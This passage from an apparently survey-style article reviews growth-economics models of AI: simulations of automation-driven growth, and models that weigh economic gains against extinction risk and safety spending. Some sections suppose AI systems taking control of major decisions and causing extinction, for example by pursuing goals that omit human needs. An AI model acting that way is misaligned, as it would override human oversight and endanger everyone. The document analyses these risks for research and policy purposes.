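For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research that society funds from its output. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the additional output funds more research. They set λ to 1 and β to 3. The two simulations differ mainly in how much faster machines improve than people.

| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
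|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in annual improvement | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation under each of three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks for ever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If AI follows past patterns, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth statistics from those years would therefore be almost useless for predicting whether an explosion was coming.

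Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a measure of increasing returns,

Φ = r · (θ_h + θ_m · s/(1 − s))

Here r is λ/β, or one third, and θ_h and θ_m are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. Capital's long-run share of income, s, is 0.36, and the factor s/(1 − s) accounts for reinvesting output in more machines. θ_h is 0.5. If AI continues past patterns, θ_m is 4.13 and Φ is about 0.95. In the computer-industry simulation, θ_m is 9.96 and Φ is about 2.

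Growth explodes if Φ exceeds 1. Below that, it settles at Φ · n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, this gives 19 percent a year, enough to double the economy about every four years. Even the cautious simulation therefore ends in very fast growth, and a slightly higher Φ would make that growth explosive. The paper's main finding is that this takes a long time. In the computer-industry simulation, Φ is twice the threshold, yet automating the last weak links still takes about 40 years.

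Jones and Tonetti call these numbers preliminary, and some have changed since the March draft. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed growth of up to 13 percent in the computer-industry simulation, while the results of the simulation based on past patterns had barely changed. Bayesian Investor's July blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) refers to a version of the paper in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 and σ is 0.2.

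### Feedback among software, hardware and general research

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, while Davidson and colleagues give each sector its own stock with its own diminishing returns. The difference matters because β varies so much between fields. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites this result as evidence against models in which research has constant returns.

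Research productivity that halves every 13 years falls by 5.3 percent a year. With λ = 1, research productivity falls by β percent for every 1 percent that technology improves. If technology improves by 1.7 percent a year, β is 5.3/1.7, or 3.1. For computer chips, Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity fell faster, by 6.8 percent a year. But chips improved by 35 percent a year, so β for hardware is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For AI software, a β of 1 corresponds to an r of 1, close to Tadepalli's central estimate.

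The explosion condition asks whether an increase in effective compute leads to a further increase at least as large. Suppose effective compute, including the stock of chips, rises by 1 percent, and AI does a share f of the research tasks in some field. With an elasticity of 1 between tasks, research effort in that field rises by f percent, and its technology eventually improves by f/β percent. Better software and hardware add directly to effective compute. AI can also raise output, part of which pays for more chips. In a simplified version with three research sectors and one sector that produces goods, growth becomes explosive if

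f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/(w · β_G) + f_Y > 1

The subscripts S, H and G stand for software, hardware and general research. f_Y is the share of labour's tasks in goods production that AI does, and w is labour's share of income. Each term on the left is the percentage that one route adds back to effective compute. The term for general research contains w because better technology also leads people to accumulate more capital, which raises output further.

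If β is 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, and labour earns two thirds of income, full automation would contribute 1 through software, 5 through hardware, 0.48 through general research and 1 through the production of goods. If AI does the same share f of tasks wherever it is used, the thresholds are as follows.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Condition | Share of tasks required |
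|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5f > 1 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | (1 + 5)f > 1 | 17% |
| All research and the production of goods | (1 + 5 + 0.48 + 1)f > 1 | 13% |

The 13 percent figure, when rounded, is the same for any labour share of income from a third to three quarters. The β for hardware matters far more. If it were 1 instead of 0.2, the three thresholds would be 100, 50 and 29 percent. Such modest automation is enough only if chips keep improving as readily as they did under Moore's Law.

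The thresholds also mark only where growth starts to accelerate, and just above them it would accelerate slowly. The simulated singularity within six years assumes much more automation, with AI doing all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress. When β_S is 1, software alone contributes exactly 1 to the condition, which is borderline. Automating 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors adds 0.25 through hardware and about 0.07 through the other two routes, for a total of 1.32. A small amount of automation outside software therefore makes the difference between steady and explosive growth. The simulation doesn't predict when AI will be able to do all software research, and Ord's doubts about literal singularities apply to it too.

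### Substitution and the speed of automation

Diminishing returns explain less of the disagreement than they appear to, because the two sets of β are based on different measures of progress. In the computer-industry simulation, a 1 percent increase in ideas improves machines by about 10 percent. If we measure progress by the productivity of machines instead of the number of ideas, β falls from 3 to 3/9.96, or 0.3, which is close to the 0.2 for hardware. Diminishing returns in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation are therefore about as mild as those in Davidson and colleagues' work.

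The papers differ much more over how well plentiful tasks can make up for scarce ones. The thresholds of 13 to 20 percent hold for σ = 1. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens at lower values if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of the economy's costs and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
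|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software does now (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% | Unlimited |
| All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% | Unlimited |

The software row shows why cheap code alone would do little for GDP, but it leaves out new tasks that AI takes over from people. The cognitive labour row includes those tasks and depends far more on σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from an essay by Jones, published this summer in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In that calculation, cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs, and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result with a cost share of one half and a σ of 0.2.

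Jones and Tonetti support a low σ with estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which are almost always below 1. A literature review argues for an average of 0.3, and recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ has to be lower still, because those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise.

Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew enormously during that time, but its price fell so far that its share of income still shrank, as one would expect if σ is below 1. If AI did 13 percent of labour's tasks at σ = 1, its share of all income would be about 9 percent, three times the current share for computers.

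Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks could matter, but find that they do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, automation adds 1.43 times its annual rate to growth when σ = 0.3 and capital's share of income is stable. For the economy to grow by 30 percent a year, machines would therefore have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. In the past, they took over 1.7 percent a year in private business and 4.2 percent in the computer industry.

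In some models, growth can explode even if automation slows down. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from the use of machines both improves them at their existing tasks and lets them take on new ones. In cases where the economy eventually becomes fully automated, the human share of tasks shrinks more and more slowly. Growth still explodes once people can accumulate capital, while wages stagnate in the long run. The long tail of human tasks may still delay the explosion.

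### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from decades of data that mostly predate modern AI, while Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent AI progress. The case for the longer record is that many important inventions did not change the growth trend. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all spread through the economy while US income per person grew by about 2 percent a year. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In his talk, Jones raised the possibility that AI is just the latest great idea needed to keep growth at 2 percent. He also gave self-driving cars as an example of slow automation, since prototypes succeeded in a desert race in 2005 and the technology was still spreading more than 20 years later.

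Some economists expect even less in the near term. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year.

People who expect faster change dispute the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model as well as its data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI. He was responding to the January draft, in which AI raised output by only 4 percent by 2040. All ideas in the model belong to a single stock, so AI cannot improve itself faster than technology in general improves. Researchers in the model also cannot concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, even though solving those would bring the largest gains.

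Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI, as a third way to perform tasks, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. He also doubts that λ and β would stay the same if AI helped scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. He concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Davidson and colleagues' model supplies one such extension by separating sectors, so that progress in software and hardware can reinforce each other even if other ideas advance more slowly. But that doesn't show that innovation will overcome every weak link, because some tasks may be bottlenecks precisely because years of well-funded effort have failed to automate them.

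Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 barely show the effect. He expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, human labour would no longer be the scarce input, and the elasticity between human and automated tasks would stop mattering. Weak links such as energy supply would remain, but most would not involve people.

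Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably still do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow. His main evidence is the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure software work. The weakest step in his argument is the assumption that this trend extends to physical tasks, because better software does not by itself make robot hands cheap or durable. He acknowledges that hardware is now the main constraint.

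Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. Bayesian Investor's forecast and Davidson and colleagues' simulation are both well outside that range. The computer industry is a precedent for fast growth, but people still did many of its essential tasks throughout the period in the data, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if AI could replace people in almost every task within a few years.

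### Slow benefits and fast harms

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, so he does not regard slow growth as a sign that AI is safe. Large economic gains require machines to take over nearly all of the scarce tasks, but someone may be able to cause great harm by disrupting just one. His example is a person using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

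The equation that limits the gains from automation also shows this asymmetry. In an economy with ten equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, output is 10 divided by the sum of 1/x over the tasks, where x is how much of each task the economy performs. When every x is 1, output is 1. If AI makes one task a hundred times as productive, output rises to 10/9.01, a gain of 11 percent. If an attack cuts one task to a hundredth of its former level, output falls to 10/109, a loss of 91 percent.

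The example exaggerates the likely damage, because people would move workers and equipment to the damaged task and repair it. Companies can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker does. The size of the harm depends on how quickly they can make these repairs and fixes, which neither the equation nor the growth data shows.

Jones's argument also supports Kokotajlo's objection to measuring takeoff by GDP. An AI that can do only a small share of the economy's tasks would barely affect growth, but it could already be dangerous if those tasks include breaking into computer systems or designing pathogens. So even the simulation with 2.5 percent growth in 2075 is compatible with a much earlier catastrophe.

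## Models that weigh economic growth against extinction risk

Advanced AI could make people far richer but might also kill them. Economists estimate how large a risk the extra income would justify, using the methods that governments use to decide how much to spend on road safety. Their models cover existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe. In some versions, the gains justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, while in others they do not justify using AI at all. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how much people gain from becoming richer when they are already rich.

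### Why richer societies value safety more

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, begins with a game of Russian roulette. Each generation chooses whether to do research. Success raises its consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability p the research causes a disaster that kills the whole generation. Jones sets the utility of being dead, meaning its value to the person, at zero. The utility of living with consumption c is

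u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where ū is a constant and γ (gamma) is risk aversion, which measures how quickly further consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + ln c, known as log utility. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of utility, without limit. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however much people consume.

Research is worth the risk as long as, approximately,

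g > p/(1 − p) · v(c), where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) · c)

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 by standard estimates and consumption per person is around $40,000. If consumption doubles, v rises from 6 to 6.7 with log utility, and to 13 with γ = 2. In both cases, life eventually becomes so valuable that a generation would rather give up research than accept even a tiny risk. Growth can continue forever only if γ is below 1.

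In a second model, scientists can also work on ideas that save lives. If γ exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is the percentage by which mortality falls when health spending rises by 1 percent, a richer society moves its researchers from consumer goods to safety. Consumption then keeps growing, but more slowly than it could. Jones puts ε between 0.1 and 0.3, so γ would have to be above roughly 1.3.

The evidence mostly supports a γ that high. Health's share of US research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, though the general growth of health care could explain this too. Two studies that followed the value of life over time found it rises about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ of around 2. But a review that compared many estimates found the value of life rises more slowly than income.

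### The argument for growing faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the widely read AI essay *Situational Awareness*, applied Jones's framework to existential risk in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020). In his model, consumption raises the risk and spending on safety lowers it. Humanity may be living in a "time of perils", already able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth raises the risk at first, but it also makes people rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner, so the total risk over time falls (excerpted in Marginal Revolution, *Stagnation is the real risk*, 2020). Catastrophe may still be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research runs into strongly diminishing returns.

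The philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology is a more plausible source of risk than consumption, as Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports. The later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, makes the yearly risk h depend on the level of technology A. Total risk is then

∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A)/(dA/dt) dA

and the probability of surviving for ever is e raised to minus this total. The right-hand side adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of years. Faster progress makes dA/dt larger, so people spend less time at each level. If the world has to pass through a stage with a yearly risk of 0.2 percent, doing so in 25 years instead of 50 reduces the chance of catastrophe from about 10 to 5 percent.

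Stopping growth is the worst choice in this model, because any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

This argument gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will ever be safe. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production method or paying for the detection of pandemics. If society consumes a fraction x of what its technology allows, the yearly risk is

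h = k · A^a · x^b, with b > a > 0 and b > 1

where k is a constant. Because b exceeds a, a society that holds consumption steady and puts all further gains into safety becomes safer. At first the planner gives up nothing, and risk rises with technology. Later, when extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, x falls quickly enough to bring the risk down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

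Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ exceeds 1. The planner gives up consumption until the benefit of consuming 1 percent more equals the harm from the added risk, which is proportional to h times the value of the future. With γ above 1, the value of the future has an upper limit while the benefit of 1 percent more consumption shrinks towards zero, so the planner has to reduce h towards zero as well. With γ at or below 1, the value of the future grows without limit, and h does not fall fast enough to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

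In an illustration with γ = 1.5, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. The formulas imply that after the peak, risk eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, and that this requires the fraction of output that people consume to fall by 1.2 percent a year.

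### When faster progress does not help

The argument changes if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. Suppose humanity has to make ten discoveries, each with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The total risk is nearly 10 percent whether the discoveries take five years or 20. If making several at once is more dangerous, faster progress raises the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good safety policy can still make faster growth the safer choice, but only to the extent that the same precautions protect against several dangers at once, as monitoring sewage for new viruses does.

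*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses their paper to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. In its example, reaching safe AI takes ten steps, and completing them in five years instead of 20 shortens the exposure to danger. This is correct only if the danger depends on how long each step lasts. If an AI system is most dangerous when developers first build or release it, hurrying does not reduce the danger and leaves less time to prepare.

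Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that faster growth can lower risk covers only a balanced acceleration, in which safety measures speed up too. They show this limit with an example like this one. Suppose the yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where t is time in years and the divisor represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule. If A grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and people may survive. If A grows faster, in proportion to 1 + t, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. They also say that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because in their model faster growth lowers risk largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

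They assume that governments choose this regulation well, but cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy falls far short. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of an early draft, made the more basic objection that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. If rivalry causes most of the risk, higher incomes will not make them stop. The forum critique *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, written with input from Trammell, argues that several objections are strong enough that the 2020 paper should not change readers' views much.

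A later comment on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that the argument probably fails if the risk ahead is high enough, as it may be with AI. It added that people worried about AI mostly want to spend more on safety at the same rate of growth, which lowers the whole risk curve. If existing technology poses a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, waiting ten years adds about 1 percentage point of risk. If AI then brings a one-off risk of 10 percent, the delay improves the chance of survival as long as safety research during the delay cuts that risk below about 9 percent.

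In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They make the narrower claim that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk, but beyond it, people have to accept more risk to get more consumption.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

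In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, Jones (2023) assumes that people face a choice between economic growth and extinction risk. Society decides once how many years, T, to run an AI that raises consumption by g = 10 percent a year but has a yearly probability h of killing everyone. Consumption then rises to e^(gT) times today's level, and the chance of survival is e^(−hT). To keep the calculation simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive immediately and that there is no growth without AI.

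One more year of AI costs each person a probability h of losing everything, and brings g more consumption. Society should therefore continue until

v(c) = g/h

For h = 1 percent, the right-hand side is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6, so society should run the AI until rising incomes raise that value to 10. How long this takes depends on γ.

| Risk aversion γ | Value of a year of life at c times today's consumption | Consumption at which it reaches 10 | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
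|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, people still gain a lot from growth when they are already many times richer than today, so they prefer safety to more growth only after consumption has risen 55-fold. With γ = 2, they prefer safety after consumption has risen by 57 percent.

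If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/h is only 5. The value of life already exceeds that, so society should never turn the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The break-even risk is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Near that point, small changes in the risk have large effects. At 1.5 percent, a society with log utility would run the AI for less than seven years instead of 40 and face a 10 percent chance of extinction. Jones describes the two risk rates he uses as "completely made up", so the model doesn't show whether the real risk is above or below the break-even point.

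The acceptable risk also depends on income. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption at that level, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. A single risk limit for the whole world would therefore be too strict for some people and too loose for others.

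### Longer lives and future generations

Jones's second model calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in exchange for permanent access to AI. It assumes growth of 2 percent a year without AI and a mortality rate of 1 percent a year, which is equivalent to a life expectancy of 100 years.

| What AI achieves | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
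| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. On Jones's scale, utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so infinite consumption would raise the utility of each year of life by only a sixth. A society that already expects 2 percent growth would gain even less.

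Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher consumption does, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If society discounts the future by 1 percent a year, a mortality rate of 1 percent makes a life worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years. Halving mortality raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A gamble with a 25 percent chance of death and a 75 percent chance of 67 years has an expected value of 50 years, the same as life without AI. Longer lives alone therefore justify a 25 percent risk, and higher consumption adds a few percentage points. The result depends on AI doubling life expectancy, which Jones assumes, and on society having no safer way to achieve the same gain.

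Giving more weight to future people can either raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If AI does not lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, which falls to zero when the future counts fully, because extinction then destroys an infinite future. If AI halves mortality, a lower discount rate can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because future generations would also live longer and, with the birth rate held constant as Jones assumes, the population would grow faster forever.

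To show that faster population growth is not essential, Jones considers a world where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction for this. People who think extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths would reject this reasoning. Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population.

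harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much depends on the way the model counts people. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when welfare rises in proportion to population. It is 36 percent when welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent under a still more cautious rule. In the first version, fast enough population growth would justify almost any risk, and a society that took such gambles repeatedly would eventually destroy itself.

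### The value of a pause

Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Tom Houlden's Effective Altruism Forum post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) adds this option, along with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year in the years without AI. Ordinary growth makes AI less attractive because people become richer anyway. With γ close to 1, AI growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, it cuts how long AI should run from 37 to 15 years. In another of Houlden's cases, society should no longer use AI at all.

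Houlden then considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI growth of 30 percent a year. In most cases the pause reduces welfare slightly, by around 0.4 percent, because it delays the benefits. It helps only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. The biggest gain is 3.3 percent of the value of the future.

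Finally, he let society choose the length of the pause. Each year of waiting lowered the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. At 10 percent, a five-year pause cuts the risk from 1 to 0.6 percent a year, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27 percent. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only when risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low.

In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind these last results. The code searched for a local optimum, a pause that is better than slightly shorter or longer ones, and missed better choices further away. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases. He left the original table in the post, below a notice of the error, and that table overstates the case against pausing. His model assumes that waiting makes AI safer, which he thinks would require investment in safety research during the pause.

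### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

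How much society should actually spend also depends on how far money reduces the risk. If x is total spending on safety, measured in years of GDP, Jones's risk function is

R(x) = (1 − f) · R₀ + f · R₀ · e^(−kx)

R₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, f is the fraction that money can remove, and k measures how effective the money is. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

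Effectiveness here means the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value. He puts the risk at 1 percent and the value of remaining life at 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000. This gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The full model assumes that money can remove up to half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Any catastrophe happens after ten years, and the model counts only people alive today.

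| Assumptions | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is optimal when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Cutting the baseline risk to a tenth, or the baseline effectiveness of spending to a fifth, is enough to make optimal spending zero.

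The large percentages do not fit the paper's own estimate of what safety is worth. In the March 2025 version, Jones calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Yet the baseline plan spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 158 percent of one year's GDP, to eliminate two thirds of that risk. The model appears to mix two units of time. It treats ten years of consumption as one unit in calculating the cost of spending, but values life in single years of consumption.

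Using years throughout has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With a 1 percent risk, the best choice in the baseline would then be to spend nothing, and the rough calculation would give 0.18 percent of GDP a year over a decade instead of 1.8 percent. Justifying spending of 8.3 percent of GDP would require an initial risk of 5 percent, and justifying 15.8 percent would require a risk of 10 percent. Those risks match the median estimates in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, which were 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. Anyone who accepts such estimates therefore still has a case for very large spending, but that case does not follow from a risk of 1 percent.

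Nobody has measured the effect of spending on the risk, so f and k are guesses. Jones varies them widely in his simulations, which shows how much they matter. The model also assumes that more money always reduces the risk at least a little, as long as some of the risk is removable. But money for AI safety could go to research that fails or that mainly helps companies build more powerful systems.

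Some effective altruists, who try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, have used the paper to argue for more funding. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), compared Jones's results with an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. By this comparison, the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. But Jones's 4 percent for the pandemic was lost economic activity, so a comparable figure for AI would have to include the cost of regulation and delayed products, not just research budgets.

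A reply to the post pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million Jones uses as the value of a life. Donors who want to save as many lives as possible could therefore agree with Jones about the value of safety and still give their money elsewhere. Impatient_Longtermist accepted this but thought Jones was addressing governments, which already use the $10 million figure in their decisions.

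### Whose risk aversion counts

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies an AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes control of major decisions. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster.) The paper compares growth of 1.75 percent a year under human control with much faster growth under AI control that ends in certain extinction at a known date. If AI raises growth to 30 percent and society discounts the future by 3 percent a year, a planner with log utility would accept AI control provided extinction is at least 42 years away. A planner with γ = 2 would require at least 379 years.

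Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would often prefer not to build an AI whose extinction risk cannot be reduced to zero, and that the world invests far too little in AI safety. The first conclusion depends on utility having a ceiling, as in Jones's work. The second requires both a high value of survival and safety research that is effective enough to justify its cost. Growiec and Prettner describe several ways an AI could cause extinction, such as pursuing a goal that leaves out something people need to live, but these affect the welfare comparison only by changing when extinction happens or how likely it is.

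All these models have a single planner who weighs everyone's interests. Growiec and Prettner doubt that the real decision will be made this way. A few leaders of AI companies may make it, and their past success in business suggests that they are less risk-averse than most people. Competition may also push them to take risks they would avoid if they could act together. Growiec and Prettner therefore suggest reading log utility partly as a description of how humanity may behave under these pressures, even though most individuals are more cautious.

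## Effects on timelines, funding and company safety policies

Foundations and AI companies have had to decide how much to spend on AI risk, and what to do if AI research speeds up, without an agreed model of either. Forecasters of timelines and takeoff borrowed more from growth economics than funders or companies did. Davidson and the AI Futures Project built Jones's equation into their models. Funders mostly read the results and used them as one argument among several. AI companies' safety policies contain no growth equation, although they measure the speed of research in units that takeoff models also use.

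### Funders and the growth reports

Davidson explained at the start of his 2021 growth report that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) wanted the report because a working estimate of when transformative AI will arrive helps it set priorities among the causes it supports. Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80 percent, and her definition of it involved a tenfold rise in world growth. If economics ruled out such growth, her forecast would have to be wrong. Davidson found no good reason in the growth literature to dismiss it. The foundation therefore used growth models directly, as a check on Cotra's forecast, whose dates came from trends in computing.

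Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, made AI risk a major priority for the foundation in 2016, when he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The reports by Roodman, Cotra and Davidson cannot explain that decision because they came out later, between 2020 and 2023. None of them gives a rule for converting a length of takeoff or a value of r into a grant budget. Jones's later estimates of optimal safety spending do offer such a rule, but for society as a whole.

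Karnofsky brought the growth reports to more readers in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series of blog posts. In one post, he imagined a machine that can copy people, which would restart Kremer's feedback loop with copying in place of births. He argued that AI that could automate science would have the same effect, and cited Roodman and Davidson for the claim that growth could then explode. In another post, he argued that today's growth cannot last. If the economy grew 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would have to produce several times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. That is a good reason not to assume 2 percent growth is permanent, but it doesn't show that growth will rise before it falls.

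Karnofsky based his timelines on Cotra's forecast and on surveys of AI researchers. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060. He used growth models to predict the consequences of automating science, and they had little effect on his timelines.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought use estimates of growth rates to decide what people should work on. They estimated that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and that the research effort AI could supply grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort will grow at close to the AI rate, and they think a century of technological progress could then happen in a decade.

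Under the steady-growth formula, g = λn/β, progress ten times as fast requires research effort to grow ten times as fast, or somewhat under 50 percent a year. AI effort has been growing far faster than that, so even strongly diminishing returns would not overturn the conclusion of their argument if thinking is what limits research. The argument is weaker for fields that have to wait for clinical trials, new buildings or long series of measurements, because those are the weak links that keep growth slow in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

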